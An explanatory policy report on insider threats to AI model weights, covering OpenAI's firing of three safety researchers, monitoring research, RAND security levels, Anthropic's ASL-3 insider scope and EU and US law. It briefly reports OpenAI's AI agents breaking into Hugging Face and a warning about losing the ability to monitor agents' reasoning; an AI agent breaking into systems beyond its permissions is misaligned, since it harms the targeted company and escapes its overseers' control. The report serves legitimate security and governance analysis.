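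All three deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company, and Greenblatt denies being the source of the leak. Balesni said OpenAI had authorised him to discuss a safety proposal with Greenblatt and that he had removed company secrets from it first. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR, a non-profit that had hired Greenblatt to help investigate how OpenAI's AI agents had broken into the company Hugging Face in July. Korbak wrote that "talking to METR was my job" in a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believes OpenAI fired him for warning that it was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning.

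Wang said OpenAI told her the reason was repeated access to an executive's email. She said she had asked the company to remove that access nearly a year earlier, and that she had opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it at once. OpenAI's spokeswoman said the access itself was not the problem.

The public evidence does not show who is right. Disappearing messages are weak evidence of a leak if, as Korbak says, they are common practice in Silicon Valley. Suppose investigators think someone has a 10 percent chance of being a leaker, and that 80 percent of leakers and 60 percent of honest researchers use disappearing messages. Finding such messages would raise the chance only to about 13 percent. OpenAI may have had other evidence and good reasons not to publish it.

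California law may also restrict the request to unlock phones. It generally forbids employers to ask for employees' personal messages, but makes an exception that lets them ask for messages reasonably relevant to an investigation of misconduct. It is less clear whether the exception covers asking an employee to open an account in front of an investigator.

SB 53 would protect the three employees only in part. Its list of protected reports does not include conversations with Greenblatt, but it might include concerns they raised with managers, if they reasonably believed the danger was catastrophic. In that case, OpenAI would have to prove that it would have fired them anyway for how they handled information.

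On 8 October the three wrote to OpenAI's safety oversight groups that the firings had discouraged colleagues from speaking freely, and urged the company to keep its promise to let outside monitors in. On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four outside assessors, including METR and Apollo Research. The agreements give employees an approved way to talk to outsiders, but a worried employee can't use it without OpenAI finding out. If an employee OpenAI has not pre-approved contacts Apollo's team, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), a copy of an NPR report.

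Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) called the terms a long way from the "employee-like access" that OpenAI CEO Sam Altman had promised in September. OpenAI told NPR that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

### Does monitoring reduce misconduct?

Monitoring can deter ordinary theft. Pierce, Snow and McAfee (2015), in *Cleaning House*, studied 392 American restaurants that installed software to detect specific billing tricks waiters use to steal. The waiters knew about the software. Suspected theft fell by roughly a fifth, and revenue rose by about 7 percent, apparently because the staff also worked harder.

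Broader monitoring can increase misconduct. For *Stripped of Agency* (2021), Thiel and colleagues gave 200 American employees a set of tasks and told half of them that they were under electronic surveillance. That half cheated more when they had the chance. The researchers think surveillance made people feel less responsible for their own conduct. The effect was weaker among employees who felt their employer treated them fairly.

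Siegel, König and Lazar (2022) combined 70 samples from earlier research on electronic monitoring. Monitoring had almost no relationship with performance. It had a positive correlation of 0.09 with counterproductive behaviour such as rule-breaking, which accounts for less than 1 percent of the variation in that behaviour between employees. The misconduct may also have led to the monitoring, since companies with more misconduct have more reason to monitor. These studies concern minor cheating and everyday rule-breaking, so they are weak evidence about an engineer who plans to sell model weights.

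The loss of tips may be a bigger harm to a lab. Suppose that, roughly as in the fraud examiners' survey, software catches five thefts in 100 and tips expose 43. Doubling what the software catches would expose five more thefts, but the lab would miss about as many if the new monitoring made staff 12 percent less likely to report a colleague. Korbak says former colleagues at OpenAI have told him they are now afraid to raise safety concerns. He is a party to the dispute, but if he is right, some of them may also hesitate to tell the security team about a colleague who is behaving strangely.

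## What do AI labs do against insiders, and what must they do?

Privacy and employment laws allow a lab to log every use of its weights. It is harder to tell how much the leading labs do in practice, because they publish only outlines of their security and outsiders have checked little of it. European and Californian law now requires them to address theft by insiders, but mostly lets them choose the safeguards.

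### RAND's measures at each level

RAND's security levels are the usual yardstick for a lab's safeguards. The table shows the main measures against insiders at each level.

| Level | Main measures against insiders |
|---|---|
| SL1 and SL2 | None designed for them |
| SL3 | An insider programme, and direct access for at most 170 people, only 20 of whom can copy the weights |
| SL4 | Further approval before even two people together can physically reach the weights |
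| SL5 | Fully isolated networks for training and research, a physical limit on outgoing data, and hardware that runs a model without releasing its weights |

RAND also advised every lab to keep its copies of the weights on a small number of monitored systems and to hire outside testers who imitate realistic attackers.

RAND based its security levels on expert judgement and published sources. It interviewed 32 people, including eight senior security staff from leading AI companies but only two specialists in insider threats. A lab that meets SL3 has done what experts think is needed, but nobody has measured how often meeting SL3 would stop a thief.

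### What the labs have said

Anthropic has described its plans in unusual detail. A list on its policy page, dating from October 2024, covers the safeguards for its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) standard, a set of protections for models above a certain level of danger (Anthropic, 2026). Under the plan, no engineer keeps permanent, highly privileged access to the weights. Someone who needs the weights must give a reason, get an employee's approval and confirm the request on a hardware device, and then receives temporary access with as few permissions as possible. Anthropic called the descriptions non-binding but said many of the measures were already in place.

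It also planned to plant fake model weights as bait and to sweep its offices for hidden recording devices, the kind of threat OpenAI faced in the Alfozan case. Bait is useful because honest employees have almost no reason to open it. Suppose that 30 percent of thieves open a fake file, but only one honest employee in 10,000 does. A lab with 4,000 staff and two thieves would on average flag 0.6 thieves and 0.4 innocent people, so 60 percent of its alarms would be right, compared with 4 percent for the detector in the earlier example. But bait misses most thieves, and it fails against a group if one member works in security and knows which files are fake.

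The table compares what five labs have said in public about access to weights, using statements and safety frameworks from 2024 and 2025.

| Lab | Who can reach the weights | Two-person approval | Limit on outgoing data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Staff with temporary, minimal permissions | Yes | Yes, on the rate of traffic |
| OpenAI | Staff whom approvers have authorised | Yes, for access to stored research weights | Yes, traffic can go only to approved destinations |
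| Google DeepMind | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |
| Meta | A core research team, or a few experts for the most dangerous models | Not specified | Not specified |
| xAI | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |

A lab may have safeguards that its safety framework does not mention. Google, for example, runs Facade on its employees' activity, but Google DeepMind's framework does not describe it. The framework's September 2025 version sets targets by RAND security level instead of listing measures. It recommends about SL2 for models that could substantially help someone make chemical or biological weapons, and SL3 or SL4 for models that could speed up or automate AI research. Since SL2 is not designed to stop insiders, a model could reach the weapons threshold without the framework recommending protection against Google's own staff.

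xAI's framework of August 2025 aimed to stop theft by a "motivated non-state actor". That phrase could include an employee, but xAI did not say so.

Independent checks are weaker still. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 promises regular audits by outside security firms. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in force since July commits the company to an outside review about once a year, but only of whether it followed its procedures. Outside experts must also review its published risk assessments in some cases, such as when an assessment covers a model that can automate AI research and the public version leaves out important information. Neither check requires anyone to test whether an approver would refuse a bad request. The two-person rules and data limits in the table are all five labs' own claims, and no public test has confirmed them.

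None of these documents explicitly mentions collusion between employees. Anthropic comes closest in its current policy, which recommends that developers of very advanced AI restrict every employee and contractor, including the chief executive and the most privileged engineers. A lab that did this would also have some protection against groups, because every member would face the same restrictions. But Anthropic recommends this for the whole industry and writes that it cannot commit to following such recommendations alone.

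### Which insiders does Anthropic's standard cover?

Anthropic's ASL-3 standard requires the company to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". People disagree about which employees count among those attackers.

The March 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* listed "internal employees" among the groups that the standard covers. Anthropic promised in a footnote to control "most insider risk", leaving out only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning skilled people working for a government. On 14 May 2025 Anthropic rewrote the footnote to promise controls against "basic insider risk" and to exclude both "sophisticated" insiders and anyone a state had compromised. The main text still listed internal employees.

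These labels are misleading because they depend on access, not skill. A basic insider is someone with no access, permanent or temporary, to systems that process the weights. A sophisticated insider is anyone who has permanent access or can request temporary access. An expert hacker in the accounts department is therefore a basic insider, while a careless training engineer is a sophisticated one. The standard covered only basic insiders, so it left out the employees who could steal the weights most easily, as well as any group that included one of them.

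Anthropic gives its reasons in the policy's list of changes. ASL-3 addresses two dangers. The first is that a model could help people with basic technical training make weapons. Anthropic argues that this becomes a serious risk when many people can use a model without its safeguards, which is more likely to happen through a widely shared trick for bypassing them than through theft. It adds that the few employees able to steal a model do not change the risk much. The second is that an AI system doing research inside the company could sabotage the work, which does not require theft.

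The first argument is strong only if a thief keeps the model private. A thief who posts the weights online gives everyone an unguarded copy, so a single employee can create the many users Anthropic worries about. RAND counted at least one such irreversible leak, and arguably two, of models that were among the most capable of their time. Anthropic's reasoning fits better when the thief sells to a single state or competitor, which has little reason to share the model.

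Critics also objected to the timing. Anthropic put ASL-3 into effect for the first time on 22 May 2025, eight days after it narrowed the footnote. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research complained that the company had quietly lowered the standard just before it had to meet it. The timing fits his reading, but it would also fit if Anthropic had examined its threat models closely because the deadline was near. Anthropic did publish the change and its explanation.

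Anthropic runs its models in data centres owned by Amazon and Google, and says the standard protects against corporate espionage teams. Critics later concluded that Anthropic had promised security even against a theft ordered by a cloud provider's executives. An Anthropic employee, giving a personal view, replied that "insider" normally means anyone with authorised access, including a partner's staff, so the May 2025 change had excluded this case. CISA's definition supports a broad reading. One critic answered that the standard would then not cover theft by some 2,000 to 3,000 people, when he and others had expected it to exclude 50 to 100. The employee agreed to press for clearer wording.

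When Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, it stopped listing required controls for future safety levels. It now uses ASL-3 only as a name for protections it already has. Anthropic promises to "maintain or improve" those protections but no longer says which insiders they must stop. The current policy doesn't mention basic insiders, and it mentions sophisticated ones only in its history of changes. Anthropic has neither restated the exclusion of sophisticated insiders as a current rule nor withdrawn it.

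*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by the British research organisation GovAI, concluded that honesty about constraints is better than commitments a company will not follow. It also warned that other companies might use Anthropic's rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Since the rewrite, outsiders can no longer compare Anthropic's safeguards against insider theft with a stated boundary.

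In the new policy, Anthropic does set a more ambitious goal. Once AI can largely automate AI research, it plans to have an "eyes on everything" system that would collect logs of all critical development work and use AI to look for concerning behaviour by human and AI insiders. Such a system could add up activity across many accounts, which is necessary to detect a theft split across them. It would face the same base-rate problem and privacy limits as any broad search, and Anthropic has not published an error rate for it.

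In July 2026, Anthropic also restricted who receives its full risk assessments. Until then, all staff with regular clearance were to receive them. Now at least 200 employees do, and the others get a version with a few details removed. The company said some of the information was too sensitive to share so widely as it grew.

### What is known about practice

Much of the evidence about OpenAI comes from people who have worked there. The Information reported in spring 2025 that the company had parted ways with some members of its insider-risk team, which OpenAI described as a restructuring. Outsiders can't tell from this whether the company's protection weakened, because OpenAI has not published the team's size or what replaced the lost posts.

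In a November 2026 Reuters report carried by NDTV, five people familiar with the matter said that OpenAI staff had been raising security concerns with the company's leaders and board since before ChatGPT launched in late 2022. They said some staff came away thinking that management cared more about keeping up with competitors. In 2023 the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote a memo titled "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab", about the risk of China infiltrating the company. He shared it with some board members later that year, after an outsider had broken into the company's internal messages.

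The most specific complaint was that OpenAI did not compartmentalize its code. It kept most of the code in a single repository, where anyone with access could see technical details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work. The repository's size and complexity may once have offered some protection, but an employee can now ask an AI agent to search it. Wide access also helps outsiders who take over an employee's account. In July, researchers at the security firm Hacktron AI broke into several OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts and reached the repository, then told the company.

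OpenAI replied that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate, strictly controlled repositories, and that the shared repository does not contain model weights. If that is right, the complaint is mainly about algorithmic insights, which are small and easy to carry away. A spokeswoman said the company invests heavily in protection against insiders, criminals and states, and that its recent actions showed that its security programme was working. OpenAI also said it now regularly reviews the security of its internal tools, which three people said it had not done in the past.

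In August 2026 the executive Thibault Sottiaux moved a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers to security infrastructure, according to one person. The move came a few weeks after OpenAI's own AI agents broke into Hugging Face, so the engineers may have spent more time containing agents than guarding against human thieves. Some of the work would help with both, since an agent and an employee need the same permission to copy a file.

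Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security" while competition is so tense. His explanation would apply to every competing lab. It also fits a pattern of companies tightening security only after an incident.

In April 2026, an outside tip led Anthropic to discover that a few contractors at data-labelling companies, who already had some access, had exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, a code that lets software use a model. They had used Anthropic's models for things outside their assigned work, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. This unauthorized access was possible for several weeks, and for about two of them it included Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable models.

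Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning of it, and nobody took weights or customer data. The contractors misused access to a model, and no public account establishes whether they acted together. Several people exploited the same flaw, and someone outside the company exposed them. This fits the evidence from fraud cases, where tips catch far more thieves than software does.

rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of Anthropic's latest risk assessment, highlights the company's admission that "offline" monitoring, which reviews activity after it has happened, did not yet cover all employees or all use of sensitive computing clusters. Even with full coverage, offline monitoring could not stop a quick theft, but a gap in coverage could leave investigators without the records they need to identify an accomplice.

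### Duties in European law

The EU's AI Act requires companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models to provide adequate cybersecurity for the models and the hardware they run on. A code of practice published in July 2025 gives the details. Signing it is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must still meet the Act's requirements and show how they do so. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which contains the rules on insiders, and Meta refused to sign any part of the code.

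Signatories have to set a security goal that covers insiders as well as outside attackers. For weights they have not released, the measures in the code include:

- background checks on employees and contractors who can, or might reasonably come to, read or change the weights;
- training for staff in recognising and reporting insider threats;
- a register of every device and location that holds the weights;
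- alerts when someone copies the weights to a device the company does not manage;
- a review at least every six months of who has access;
- limits on how much an interface to the weights can output.

A company may use other measures if they achieve the same aims. The list corresponds well to the signals of weight theft a detector should look for. A lab that kept an accurate register and reviewed its access lists could also more easily work out how many people a theft needs. But the code has no specific measure against employees who work together, and a company could satisfy it with one approver chosen by the requester.

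The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026, with fines of up to 3 percent of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can demand documents and evaluate models. It is not yet clear whether the Commission will look closely at insider safeguards.

### Duties in American law

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of the most powerful models to publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must describe how the company protects unreleased model weights against unauthorised transfer "by internal or external parties". The state's Attorney General can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a violation.

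SB 53 sets no minimum level of protection, so a company that promised little would comply by keeping that promise. A company that promised a specific safeguard, such as a two-person rule, would violate the law by ignoring it, which gives companies a reason to describe their safeguards in general terms. They can also remove details from the public version to protect trade secrets or their own security. This is reasonable, since a full description would help a thief, but it makes the published frameworks hard to compare.

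The law requires a developer to report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency services office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. Theft of weights counts as such an incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. If an engineer copied and sold a complete model, the lab would have no duty under this provision to tell the state unless someone was killed or injured as a result.

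Federal law addresses insider threats at AI labs mainly through military purchasing. The defence act for the 2026 financial year, enacted in December 2025, requires the Defense Department to write security requirements for the AI systems it buys. These must cover risks from contractors' own workforces, including insider threats. The requirements apply through contracts, so they would not bind a lab that sells nothing to the department. The act also does not create a general duty to report insiders.

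Congress was still discussing such a duty in 2026. In a letter of 14 May, Senator Jim Banks (2026) asked which incidents AI companies should have to report, and gave China's theft of an advanced model's weights as an example. On 7 October he asked the Pentagon to find out what leading labs do against spies, which assets they consider most sensitive and how they control employees' access. That letter announced no binding requirement, as IANS noted in *US senator warns of China threat in military AI models*.

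### The senators' nine questions

Senator Jim Banks and Senator Chuck Grassley, who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, had already sent similar questions to Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Safe Superintelligence, Thinking Machines Lab and xAI on 29 April 2026. Banks' *Senator Banks Raises Concerns Over Chinese Espionage Targeting U.S. Artificial Intelligence Sector* (2026) gives the text of the letter, which is the same for all nine companies.

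Several of the senators' questions cover information that no lab has made public. They asked how many people have direct or indirect privileged access to the weights and how that number has changed. They asked whether each company believes it can secure its weights against Chinese spies and, if not, what it would need to do so. They also asked how each company vets and monitors people in privileged roles, and whether it would notify the government of a suspected theft.

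The number of people with access would be especially useful because an outsider could compare it with RAND's benchmark of 20 people who can copy the weights, and use it to calculate how many pairs of possible thieves a lab has. However, companies could interpret "indirect privileged access" differently, which would make their figures hard to compare.

The letter's questions focus on China. They cover how many Chinese nationals each company employs and which jobs those employees may not hold, but not employees of other nationalities or collusion between employees. A company could therefore answer every question fully without revealing whether two of its engineers could steal a model together.

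The senators' published text set a deadline of 26 May, while Axios' *Senators interrogate AI firms on China safeguards* reported 20 May. None of the nine companies is known to have published its answers. They may have replied privately, and they have a legitimate reason not to disclose who can access their weights. But the letters have not yet helped the public judge any lab's insider safeguards.

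### Who could check a lab's claims?

A law or a promise is worth more if someone outside the company can check whether the company is complying with it. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a RAND study, examines seven American systems for enforcing security rules in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care, then sets out four options for AI. The table lists the checks the study proposes under each option, and the last column applies them to insider safeguards.

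| Option | Proposed checks | What the checks could establish about insiders |
|---|---|---|
| Standards enforced by the government | Audits, inspections on site, government attack tests, incident and risk reports, protected whistleblowers | Whether access lists match real access, whether approvers refuse bad requests, and what staff will report only in confidence |
| Authorisation to sell to the federal government | Outside audits, software scans, incident reports | Whether a supplier has rules and its records show that staff follow them |
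| Certification by an industry body | Outside audits, software scans, incident reports | The same, against standards the companies helped to write |
| Self-regulation with government help | None required | Whatever the company chooses to show |

The software scans in the second and third options would do little here. They find outdated programs and badly configured servers, but a custodian who approves a friend's request has not exploited any flaw in the software.

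Audits are more useful, though they check whether a safeguard operates rather than whether the people operating it are honest. Suppose 1 percent of a lab's transfers went through without the required second approval. An auditor who examined 50 random transfers would have a 39 percent chance (1 − 0.99⁵⁰) of finding at least one without that approval. With 300 transfers, the chance would be 95 percent. But if Anna and Ben were working together, their transfer would have both approvals, and the auditor would record it as correct.

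A lab could itself test its approvers with harmless requests that they should reject, which would reveal more. A tester could also ask a volunteer to seek a colleague's help in breaking a rule. The first option would give the government the authority to require attack tests. It is also the only one of the four options for which the study lists whistleblower protection. That protection matters because an employee may know that colleagues share passwords or approve requests without reading them.

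Mitch and colleagues expect government standards to achieve the highest security and the widest compliance, but also to cost companies the most. They rate authorisation for federal sales in the middle, because labs could avoid it by not selling to the government, and industry certification somewhat lower, because companies would have weak reasons to join. They expect self-regulation to cost and achieve the least. The help they suggest under that option includes access to the government's vetting programmes, which the White House has since offered in principle in NSPM-11.

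These ratings are judgements about hypothetical systems, and they concern security in general. The case for government inspection is somewhat stronger for insiders than for hackers, because a company learns about many outside attacks from customers or security researchers, while few people outside a lab can see how its approvers behave. But inspectors would learn where the weights are, who can reach them and which safeguards are weak, so the government would have to vet inspectors at least as carefully as the custodians they inspect.
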